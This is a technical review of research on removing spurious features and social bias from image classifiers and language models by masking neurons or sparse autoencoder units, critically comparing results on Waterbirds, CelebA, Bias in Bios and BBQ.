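Ahsan and colleagues report that accuracy on Waterbirds with ResNet-50 rose sharply as they muted the first units, then stayed level until they had muted over 70%. They take this as a sign of stable separation between spurious and core features. But on balanced images, units for the bird should have correlations near zero and so fall in the middle of the ranking, where muting 70% of all units should remove many of them. If accuracy didn't fall, most units in the middle probably contributed little to the prediction.

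Many SAE units may rarely be active, and muting those changes almost nothing. The curve would then have a long plateau even if the active units mixed core and spurious features. Repeating the test with only the active units would show how much of the plateau is due to separation.

Their table also lacks two comparisons. One is masking the original neurons, chosen by the same ranking. The top 1% would be about 20 of ResNet-50's 2,048 neurons. If masking those worked nearly as well, the SAE would be unnecessary, at least for this network.

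The other comparison is muting random SAE units. An SAE's reconstruction is never perfect, so accuracy can change even when every unit stays active. Without this comparison, we can't rule out that some of the gain comes from passing the activations through the SAE. The sharp initial rise on Waterbirds suggests that the choice of units matters there, but the paper has no such curve for ISIC, where the gain was largest.

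*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) makes both comparisons in a different kind of model, CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with short texts, such as "a photo of" followed by each class name. Joseph and colleagues trained SAEs that expand each layer's 768 activations to 49,152 units. They muted the units whose average activation was higher by at least some threshold on images with the spurious feature. On CelebA they reversed the usual task, so the model had to classify gender, with blond hair as the spurious feature.

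They chose the threshold on validation images using two rules. Under the strict rule, they looked for gains in both overall and worst-group accuracy. Under the relaxed rule, they accepted a loss of up to 4% in the other groups. The table shows worst-group accuracy for the best layer.

| What they masked | CelebA, strict | CelebA, relaxed | Waterbirds, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.8% | 77.8% | 22.4% |
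| Random SAE units | 77.8% | 78.9% | 22.4% |
| Original neurons, same rule | 78.9% | 80.6% | 22.4% |
| SAE units | 81.1% | 86.7% | 24.6% |

The choice of units matters, since muting random units had almost no effect across all layers and several types of SAE. SAE units also did better than neurons, but the gains under the strict rule are small. The reported percentages fit a CelebA test set with 180 images per group, in which a rise from 77.8% to 81.1% is six images. On Waterbirds, the relaxed rule raised worst-group accuracy to 36.6%, still far below the 50% expected by chance with two classes.

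Under the strict rule, masking neurons left Waterbirds accuracy unchanged to two decimal places in every layer. The search probably selected a threshold that masked no neurons, or almost none, because every other threshold did worse on the validation images. So the experiment is evidence that masking neurons doesn't help CLIP on this task, but it doesn't measure how much harm masking would do. CLIP also wasn't trained on Waterbirds or CelebA, so its neurons may mix features differently from those of a fine-tuned ResNet-50.

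Joseph and colleagues found that the best layers were in the later half of the network for CelebA and earlier for Waterbirds. They suggest that spread-out features such as backgrounds are easier to isolate before the network combines them with others. If so, some backgrounds would be harder to isolate with an SAE on the last layer.

### Splitting a neuron by its inputs

Instead of learning new units, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, divide an existing neuron into "virtual" neurons. They assume that a polysemantic neuron is active for different features because different neurons in the layer below feed it. For each of the 100 images that activate neuron $k$ most, they estimate how much each neuron $i$ in the layer below contributed:

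$$R_i = A_i\,\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}$$

$A_i$ and $A_k$ are the two neurons' activations. They then group the images with similar contributions into clusters, usually two, and treat each cluster as a virtual neuron. They assign a new image to the virtual neuron whose contributions are most similar to the image's. One neuron they split this way in a ResNet-50 responded to both lipstick and boars.

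Dreyer and colleagues tested whether the images in each cluster looked alike, using distances between CLIP's representations of them. On ResNet models, the images in their clusters were more alike than those in clusters based on the activations themselves. They did not mask any virtual neurons and left correcting models to future work.

The method may not suit neurons that mix a bird with its background. It assigns each image to a single virtual neuron, which works if the features appear in different images, such as lipstick in one and a boar in another. But every Waterbirds image shows both a bird and a background. If the neuron responds to both, masking the virtual neuron for "water" would remove the whole activation, including the part that came from the bird. The method also builds its clusters only from the images with the highest activations, so it can miss a weak response to the background.

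Other research has tested whether less mixed features make classifiers more robust in general. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on the activations of a ResNet-18 and on the units of an SAE fitted to them. With correct labels, accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes was about the same (66.8% and 66.1%). When they replaced 90% of the training labels with random wrong ones, the classifier on SAE units reached 45.7% and the one on activations reached 34.5%. On sketches, restyled images and corrupted images, the SAE's advantage was less than one percentage point.

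These results don't show that separate features protect against shortcuts. Random label errors are not correlated with any feature, so a classifier can resist them by fitting the training data less closely. But a spurious feature is correlated with the label, so if a unit responds only to water, a classifier trained on biased data would use it as a shortcut unless someone muted it.

### Removing a direction

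Muting an SAE unit subtracts only the amount of the feature that the unit itself detected. A projection instead removes everything that lies along the unit's direction, whatever its source. If $d_j$ has length 1, and leaving out the decoder's constant, the projection removes

$$(d_j \cdot \hat z)\, d_j = \Big(h_j + \sum_{k \neq j} h_k\,(d_j \cdot d_k)\Big)\, d_j$$

Muting removes only the first term in the brackets. The projection also removes the sum, which contains the contributions of all other units whose directions overlap with $d_j$. This is useful if those units also respond to the background, which can happen if the ranking missed some background units. But if one of them responds to the bird, the projection also removes part of the bird signal.

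*Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju, 2026) uses a projection of this kind in a method called DIAL. DIAL works on CLIP's image embeddings, the final vectors that CLIP compares with text. It needs descriptions of the spurious feature, such as "land background", but no labelled images. It ranks SAE units by the product of two quantities: how much more active the unit is on images that CLIP itself matches to the description, and how similar the unit's direction is to the description's embedding. It then removes most or part of each image embedding's component in the space that the top-ranked units' directions span.

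DIAL changes only the images whose embedding is closer to the average of another class than to that of the predicted class, or whose nearest neighbours have a different prediction. With the larger of two CLIP models, worst-group accuracy rose from 31.9% to 68.7% on Waterbirds and from 73.4% to 85.2% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell by about one point on Waterbirds and rose on CelebA. On ISIC, with a version of CLIP for medical images, worst-group accuracy rose from 42.2% to 68.4%.

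Yalavarthi and colleagues report that the projection worked much better than zeroing the same units. They suggest that zeroing leaves behind spurious units that the ranking missed. They acknowledge that the projection can affect other features whose directions are close to the spurious ones.

Selecting which images to change seems to limit this damage. On Waterbirds, a variant of DIAL that changed every image reached only 51.6% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 69.2% when only the selected images were changed. On CelebA, the difference was only 0.3 points with the same CLIP model. Yalavarthi and colleagues explain that removing the feature everywhere harms images that CLIP already classified well. Selection may also help because the background is useful on most images where it agrees with the bird, and a method that leaves those images alone preserves that benefit.

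The results also depend on the SAE. With two other types of SAE, DIAL's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 41.5% and 56.0% instead of 68.7%. A method that combines text prompts without an SAE reached 64.2%, with higher average accuracy than DIAL. So on Waterbirds, finding the directions with an SAE isn't clearly better than simpler approaches.

### When the directions overlap

Removing the spurious feature's direction leaves the core feature intact only if the two directions are perpendicular. If the angle between them is $\theta$, an orthogonal projection shrinks the core direction to $\sin\theta$ times its original length. In the constructed example, $\cos\theta \approx 0.61$, so 79% of the length remains. If the last layer is not retrained, much more of the core signal can be lost, because the layer's weights don't match the remaining direction.

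Feature directions in image classifiers are not generally perpendicular. *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) found that the directions of three artefacts in a ResNet-18 trained on ISIC images were not perpendicular to the directions that separate the classes on clean images. The direction for light reflections also responded to pale skin, which might matter for the diagnosis. The paper proposes suppressing an artefact only under certain conditions, because the same feature can be irrelevant for one class and useful for another.

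Correlated data can also make directions overlap more than necessary. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) shows this for concept activation vectors, which point from the activations of images without a concept towards those of images with it. In networks trained on CelebA, concepts that often occur together, such as beards and neckties, have similar vectors.

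This can be a serious problem in the linear model. The difference between the average activations on water and on land points along the background direction $b$ when the data is balanced. When bird and background have correlation $q$, it points along $b + qa$, where $a$ is the bird's direction. The table shows the effect of removing different directions in the constructed example, with the old weights and the same noise as before.

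| Direction removed | $A$ | $B$ | Accuracy, bird and background agree | Accuracy, they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 2.2 | 100% | 5.5% |
| $b$, from balanced data | 0.53 | 0 | 86% | 86% |
| $b + 0.9a$, from biased data | 0.11 | −0.10 | 51% | 66% |
| The part of $b$ perpendicular to $a$ | 1.4 | 1.34 | 100% | 54% |
| $b$, with SPLICE on balanced data | 1.4 | 0 | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Removing the direction from biased data destroys most of the bird signal and reverses the effect of the background, so water becomes evidence for a landbird. The reversal happens because the remaining activations are uncorrelated with the background in the biased data. The bird is correlated with the background there, so the background's effect must offset the bird's. Refitting the last layer can enlarge both coefficients, but the background's coefficient $B$ will always be $-0.9$ times the bird's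 coefficient $A$.

Any method that removes a concept perfectly faces this conflict, not just projections. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) uses information theory to study how much information can survive when a method removes every trace of a concept. Suppose a dataset has two equally common birds whose backgrounds match in 95% of images. By a standard inequality, activations with no information about the background can carry at most 0.29 bits about the bird, although identifying the bird takes 1 bit. Perfect removal on data this biased must therefore discard most of the core feature. This is another reason to use balanced data when estimating what to remove.

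Erogullari and colleagues instead add a penalty that pushes the concept vectors to be perpendicular to each other. In VGG16 and ResNet-18, the vectors became almost perpendicular and separated images with and without each concept nearly as well as before. They report that removing a shortcut along the new vectors had less effect on correlated concepts. But the penalty changes only the vectors, not how the network stores the features. If the true directions overlap, removing the part of $b$ that is perpendicular to $a$ preserves the bird feature but leaves much of the background in place. In the example, accuracy is only 54% when the bird and background don't match.

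SPLICE, the method of Holstege and colleagues, avoids this trade-off in the linear model because its slanted projection removes $b$ completely and leaves $a$ unchanged. Two earlier methods, LEACE and SAL, remove the same directions. LEACE changes the activations as little as possible, and SAL uses a perpendicular projection, but neither accounts for the task, so both can also reduce the activations' covariance with the label. In Holstege and colleagues' text classification experiments with a penalised refit, SPLICE had higher average and worst-group accuracy than LEACE and SAL when the task and the unwanted concept were strongly correlated.

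*MANCE* (Avitan, 2026) removes a concept without restricting the removal to linear directions. It changes activations step by step until a classifier can no longer detect the concept, and it limits each step to the range of variation found in natural inputs. This limit is meant to preserve correlated information, and Avitan reports a better balance between removal and preservation than with unrestricted steps.

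For images, the evidence on SPLICE comes from raw pixels. Holstege and colleagues used it to remove smiling while preserving glasses in 10,000 CelebA portraits where smiling and wearing glasses were strongly correlated. SPLICE tended to darken the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lighten it for people without them, which keeps glasses easy for a linear classifier to detect. They did not measure worst-group accuracy on these images or apply SPLICE to an image classifier's neurons.

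## What happens when bias neurons are masked in language models?

Researchers have also masked neurons in language models, which are networks trained to predict text. They usually do this to remove a concept, such as a news topic, or to stop the model from relying on a person's gender or religion. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) tested how masking neurons for one concept affects other concepts. The tasks included sorting news articles into four topics (AG News) and encyclopedia entries into 14 categories (DBpedia-14). For each class, the researchers ranked the neurons in the second-to-last layer by how active they were on texts of that class, and called the top ones salient.

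In an experiment on positive and negative film reviews, the 30% of GPT-2's neurons most salient for one class overlapped by more than 60% with the 30% most salient for the other. Two random selections of that size would overlap by about 30%. But this is weak evidence of mixing, because a neuron that is highly active on every text is salient for both classes even if it doesn't respond to sentiment.

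### Masking only part of a neuron's range

Haider and colleagues noticed that a salient neuron often takes somewhat different values for different classes. They therefore zero it only when its value is typical of the target class. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation on texts of that class, they set the activation to zero when it lies between

$$\mu - 2.5\sigma \quad\text{and}\quad \mu + 2.5\sigma$$

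and leave it unchanged otherwise. For a normal distribution, this range covers about 98.8% of the target class's values. It protects other classes only to the extent that their values fall outside it.

The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, when Haider and colleagues removed one class at a time. They masked 50% of the layer's neurons in GPT-2 and BERT, two early language models, and 30% in the newer Llama-3.2-3B.

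| Model and dataset | Target class, full mask | Other classes, full mask | Target class, range only | Other classes, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG News | −27.1 | +1.2 | −26.1 | +1.3 |
| GPT-2, AG News | −87.1 | −15.5 | −84.9 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, DBpedia-14 | −81.0 | −15.4 | −78.2 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AG News | −93.4 | −66.0 | −93.5 | −48.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DBpedia-14 | −99.2 | −91.2 | −98.6 | −66.3 |

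The losses in Llama come closest so far to the catastrophe that Ahsan and colleagues expected from masking neurons directly. But Haider and colleagues don't report masking an equal number of random neurons, so we can't tell how much of the damage comes from masking mixed neurons and how much from losing 30% of a layer. They had also fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 on these tasks but gave Llama a few examples in its prompt instead, so masking may have disrupted Llama's ability to do the task at all.

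Limiting the mask to a range usually reduced the damage to other classes, but for one of the four news topics in GPT-2, the limited mask lowered accuracy on the other topics by 8.0 points, compared with 2.4 for the full mask. The probability the model gave to the correct answer on those topics fell by 51 points, compared with 4 for the full mask.

Range-limited masking suits mutually exclusive concepts. A news article has one topic label, so a neuron's value can indicate which topic produced it. Core and spurious features occur in the same input, so a single value reflects both. In the constructed example, the mixed neuron $z_3 = 0.8c + 1.2s$ has a value of 2.0 for a waterbird on water, 0.4 for a landbird on water, −0.4 for a waterbird on land, and −2.0 for a landbird on land. With balanced data, the range for "water" runs from −0.8 to 3.2, which includes every value except −2.0. Range-limited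 masking would therefore remove the neuron's evidence about the bird in three of the four groups. If the background neuron $z_2$ were also fully masked, accuracy in those three groups would be 88.5%, the same as when both neurons are fully masked, and only landbirds on land would benefit.

### Full masking and partial suppression in SAE units

If overlapping values are the problem, a sparse autoencoder might help by producing units whose values overlap less. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, tested this with the language models Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1. They used AG News, DBpedia and three other datasets, whose concepts were emotions, parts of speech and types of named entity.

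They first measured how well each unit's activations separate the $k$ concepts in a dataset. If $f_{ji}$ is the distribution of unit $j$'s activations on concept $i$, $M_j$ is the average of these distributions and $H$ is entropy, the score is

$$D_j = \sqrt{\frac{H(M_j) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_{ji})}{\log_2 k}}$$

The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The table gives the average over all units for Gemma-2-2B.

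| Units | Parts of speech | AG News | Emotions | DBpedia | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| SAE with 16,000 units | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| SAE with 65,000 units | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |

SAE units score higher on every dataset, but part of the increase may reflect how rarely they are active. Fereidouni and colleagues give a unit the maximum score of 1 if all its activations come from one concept, so a unit that responds to a single text would count as perfectly separated.

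They then tried to remove one concept at a time, using full masking and several forms of partial suppression. Their own method, Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP), multiplies each activation by one minus the estimated probability that it came from the target concept. If a value is three times as likely under the target as under all the other concepts combined, that probability is 0.75, so APP keeps a quarter of the activation. If the target is one of four concepts equally likely to produce the value, APP keeps three quarters. Like range-limited masking, APP changes only values within 2.5 standard deviations of the target's mean.

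An intervention's score is the drop on the target concept minus the average drop on other concepts, measured for both accuracy and the model's confidence. SAE units scored better than the original neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons with APP and in all 40 with AURA, an earlier method of partial suppression. With full masking, they scored better in only 19 of 40, so separating the features gave no consistent advantage.

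That last result seems to conflict with the image experiments, in which Joseph and colleagues fully muted SAE units in CLIP and got better results than with neurons. The difference may come from how each group chose units. Joseph and colleagues picked units that were more active with the spurious feature than without it, while for full masking, Fereidouni and colleagues picked units that were highly active on the target concept, which can include units that are highly active on everything. AURA picks units by how well their activations distinguish the concept, so its advantage over full masking may come partly from better selection and not only from gentler suppression.

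APP also caused the smallest increase in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Partial suppression can work here because no retraining follows to undo it, unlike in Zheng and colleagues' experiment on CelebA. But APP still scales the whole activation, including any core signal in it.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) describes an experiment much closer to Waterbirds. It used Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test set contained equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

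They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and corrected it with a method they call SHIFT:

1. Find the SAE units that most affect the classifier's answers on the biased data. There were 67, from SAEs trained on several parts of the network.
2. Inspect the texts that activate each unit most and the words it promotes. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 units irrelevant to profession, such as units that promote words associated with women.
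3. Set those 55 units to zero.
4. Optionally, continue training the classifier on the same biased data.

They also tried SHIFT with ordinary neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of the neurons. Instead, they used the labels of the balanced set to find the 55 neurons with the largest effect on the classifier's gender accuracy and fixed them at their average values. They call this the neuron skyline, because it uses information that SHIFT doesn't have. The feature skyline selects 55 SAE units in the same way and sets them to zero.

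In the table, gender accuracy is how often the classifier answers "professor" for men and "nurse" for women. A value of 50% means its answers match gender no more often than chance. The last two columns follow from the first two because the four groups are equally large. If $P$ is profession accuracy and $G$ is gender accuracy, in percent, average accuracy is $P + G - 50$ for the two groups seen in training and $P - G + 50$ for the other two.

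| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Male professors and female nurses | Female professors and male nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 55 neurons masked, chosen with labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 98.7% | 52.3% |
| 55 SAE units muted, chosen by inspection (SHIFT) | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% |
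| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

Masking neurons more than doubled accuracy for female professors and male nurses, and lowered it by less than a point for male professors and female nurses. It did worse than SHIFT mainly because the classifier still relied on gender. Similarly, Le and colleagues found on ISIC that masking the neurons with the highest spurious scores did little damage but didn't remove the patch's influence. Masking may also have removed some evidence about profession without much effect on accuracy for male professors and female nurses, since gender would make up for the loss in those groups.

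The comparison also favours SAE units because 55 neurons may carry a smaller share of the gender information than 55 SAE units. In a separate grammar task, Marks and colleagues explained most of the model's performance with fewer than 100 SAE units and error terms, but needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. A fairer test would keep masking neurons until gender accuracy fell to 54%, then compare profession accuracy with SHIFT's.

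They report that SHIFT without further training matches the feature skyline, which had a profession accuracy of 88.5%, a gender accuracy of 54.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 62.9%. These three numbers cannot all describe the same balanced test set. The formulas above give average accuracies of 92.8% and 84.2% for the two pairs of groups. If one group in either pair had an accuracy of 62.9%, the other would need more than 100% to reach that pair's average.

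Further training raised SHIFT's worst-group accuracy to 89.0%, even though gender still predicted profession perfectly in the training data. With most of the gender information gone, the classifier had to use other evidence to lower its loss. The last layer in NeuronTune probably does the same.

Later work supports the main result. *Decoding Dark Matter (2024)* used SAEs specialised for the task's subject matter and raised SHIFT's profession accuracy by another 1.7 points. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models (2026)* repeated the test on three language models. Its method selected fewer SAE units than SHIFT and reached a similar profession accuracy, with gender accuracy near 50%.

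### An automated score for removing spurious correlations

A person has to inspect every unit in SHIFT, which makes it slow to compare many SAEs. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks (2024)* automated the selection and turned the result into a score, which later work calls spurious correlation removal (SCR):

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

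Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy on balanced data, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy after muting, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. A score of 0 means muting didn't help, and 1 means it closed the whole gap to the oracle. For Marks and colleagues' profession accuracies, the score is 0.86 for SHIFT without further training and 0.44 for masking neurons.

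In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) included SCR in a set of eight tests, which they used to compare more than 200 SAEs they had trained. For SCR, they set between 5 and 500 units to zero at a time, using both Bias in Bios and Amazon reviews. They chose zero because this works only if they have found all the units that carry the unwanted concept, whereas pushing a few units to extreme values can change a model's behaviour even if other units also carry the concept. Matryoshka SAEs did best on SCR. These SAEs learn several nested sets of units, and the smaller sets must also reconstruct the activations.

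*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports much lower scores than the 0.86 above. For a widely used SAE for Gemma-2-2B, the average score was 0.174 after muting 10 units and 0.351 after muting 500. These scores don't show that SHIFT fails on larger models, because the tests differ. SCR mutes automatically selected units in a single layer, while Marks and colleagues muted units throughout a small network after inspecting each one.

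Chanin also found that SCR is a poor measure of an SAE's quality, and concludes that researchers should not use it to evaluate SAEs. When he muted 500 units, the score fell as the SAEs trained, which would mean training made them worse. With 10 units, it fell for two of the four SAEs he tested. On artificial data with known features, SAEs that recovered the features better tended to score lower when he muted many units.

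Successful bias removal does not prove that the features are separate. Muting hundreds of mixed neurons could also remove gender, along with much other information that a classifier doesn't need to tell professors from nurses. A high score on a task with only two professions would not rule out that loss.

### Zeroing a few dozen neurons

Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, masked far fewer neurons, without an SAE or any retraining. They chose neurons by comparing pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute, such as "The Christian was applying for the job" and "The Muslim was applying for the job". A neuron's score is

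$$\text{BiasScore}_i = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \big|\mu(a^{(1)}_{i,p}) - \mu(a^{(2)}_{i,p})\big|$$

where $P$ is the set of pairs and $\mu(a)$ is the neuron's average activation over a prompt. They then zeroed between 1 and 40 of the highest-scoring neurons.

They measured bias with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social groups. In its ambiguous questions, the text doesn't contain the answer, so the model should say it can't tell. In the others, the text contains the answer. A positive bias score means the model leans towards stereotypes, and a negative score means it leans against them. The table gives the bias scores for questions about religion after they zeroed the neurons that scored highest for religion.

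| Model | Neurons zeroed | Bias, ambiguous questions | Bias, answer in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33% | 3.74% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 5.00% | 4.76% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 3.67% | 4.63% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40 | 6.67% | 6.62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00% | 3.84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 6.67% | 4.00% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | 1.50% | −1.67% |

The effect changes direction as more neurons are masked. Martra and colleagues explain that their score ignores the sign of each neuron's response, so it selects neurons that push against a stereotype as well as neurons that push towards it. Suppose three neurons contribute 5, −4 and 2 to a model's total bias of 3. Masking the largest in magnitude leaves −2, and masking the two largest leaves 2. Masking the background neuron in the constructed example can backfire for the same reason.

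Some of the changes may also be noise. All the ambiguous scores in the table are consistent with a test of 600 questions. If the test had 600 questions, the fall from 5.33% to 3.67% means the surplus of stereotyped answers over counter-stereotyped ones dropped from 32 to 22, while in Llama-3.2-3B it dropped more, from 36 to 9. But Martra and colleagues don't compare either change with the effect of zeroing random neurons, so it is unclear how much of the change depends on choosing neurons that respond to religion.

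Llama-3.2-1B's general ability barely changed. Its scores on five benchmarks of language modelling, knowledge and reasoning were between 97.9% and 101.3% of the original scores, averaging 99.49%. Martra and colleagues conclude that bias and general ability depend on separable circuits.

The evidence for this is weak. Even 40 neurons are only 0.03% of the 131,072 candidates, and zeroing so few would probably do little damage whatever features they carried. The benchmark results for Llama-3.2-1B also come from runs that zeroed 5 or 20 neurons, not 40. For Llama-3.2-3B, Martra and colleagues ran no general benchmarks on the version with 20 religion neurons zeroed, which had the largest change in bias.

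Retention percentages can also make a loss look smaller than it is. The lowest figure, 97.9%, comes from a science test on which the original model scored 37.2% and guessing would score about 25%. The drop of 0.77 points is about 6% of the model's advantage over guessing, though it may be noise. Broad benchmarks could also miss damage to a specific kind of knowledge. If the zeroed neurons help the model answer factual questions about religion, a test of religious history would show the damage more clearly than an average over 57 subjects.

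### Word forms that look like mixed features

Some neurons in language models may appear to carry several features when they carry only one. A neuron that is active for "bank" in texts about both loans and rivers seems to respond to two unrelated concepts, but it might respond only to the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested this with 407 words with at least two distinct senses. They measured how similar neuron activations were in pairs of sentences that shared a word but not its meaning, and in pairs that shared a meaning but used different words.

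Sharing a word produced more overlap than sharing a meaning in all nine models Ait Hou and Hwa tested, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In the largest, LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning. About 57% of the input pairs that activated neurons flagged as polysemantic shared a word form. That figure applies only to inputs with ambiguous words, and Ait Hou and Hwa do not claim that shared word forms cause all mixing.

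SAEs didn't solve the problem, since between 18% and 36% of the units active for a word responded similarly to both of its senses. An SAE for GPT-2 with four times as many units did no better. These percentages are approximate because they are based on about ten sentences per sense. One unit responded similarly to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "cell". It was automatically labeled as a unit for intensifying adjectives and adverbs.

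Ait Hou and Hwa also masked neurons in GPT-2 by fixing them at their average values. Masking the neurons that preferred one sense of a word raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences with that sense and by 0.10 on sentences with the other. Masking the neurons that preferred the other sense raised perplexity on sentences with that sense by only 0.55, a smaller change than the 0.64 drop from masking random neurons. Masking neurons that responded equally to both senses changed perplexity by at most 0.17. So some neurons can control one sense separately, but the evidence is much stronger for one set of senses than for the other.

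Some prompts in *Fairness Pruning* differ only in whether they say "heavy" or "light", or "Black" or "Asian". A high-scoring neuron might carry a concept of body weight or race, or it might just respond to one of these words. If it responds to "light" in every sense, masking it could also affect sentences about lamps. Comparing the neuron's response to "light" in both senses with its response to "slim" would help tell these cases apart.

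In an image classifier, a neuron that responds to both a skin lesion and a coloured patch might also be detecting a single feature they share, such as a rounded edge. Masking the neuron would remove evidence about the lesion either way, but if it carried only the shared feature, an SAE could not split it into a lesion unit and a patch unit.

### Comparing these measures with worst-group accuracy

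The profession test is the easiest to compare with the image experiments because it also has four groups. It is harder than Waterbirds in one respect, since its training data contain no minority examples. SHIFT depends on a person recognising that a unit represents gender, which may be easier with words than with image regions.

In the tests that remove one class at a time, success means lower accuracy on the target class, and damage is measured on texts from other classes. These tests don't show whether a model can still use a core feature when the same input contains a spurious one. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds depends on that ability.

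BBQ's bias score can improve when a model gets worse. A model that answered every question at random would score about zero, the ideal value, but its worst-group accuracy would be low. A lower bias score therefore does not mean that worst-group accuracy has improved.

NeuronTune offers a more direct comparison because Zheng and colleagues report worst-group accuracy for both text and images. Its mask raised this accuracy less on their two text datasets than on their two image datasets. But they also used a different type of network for text, so the smaller gains may not be due to language itself.
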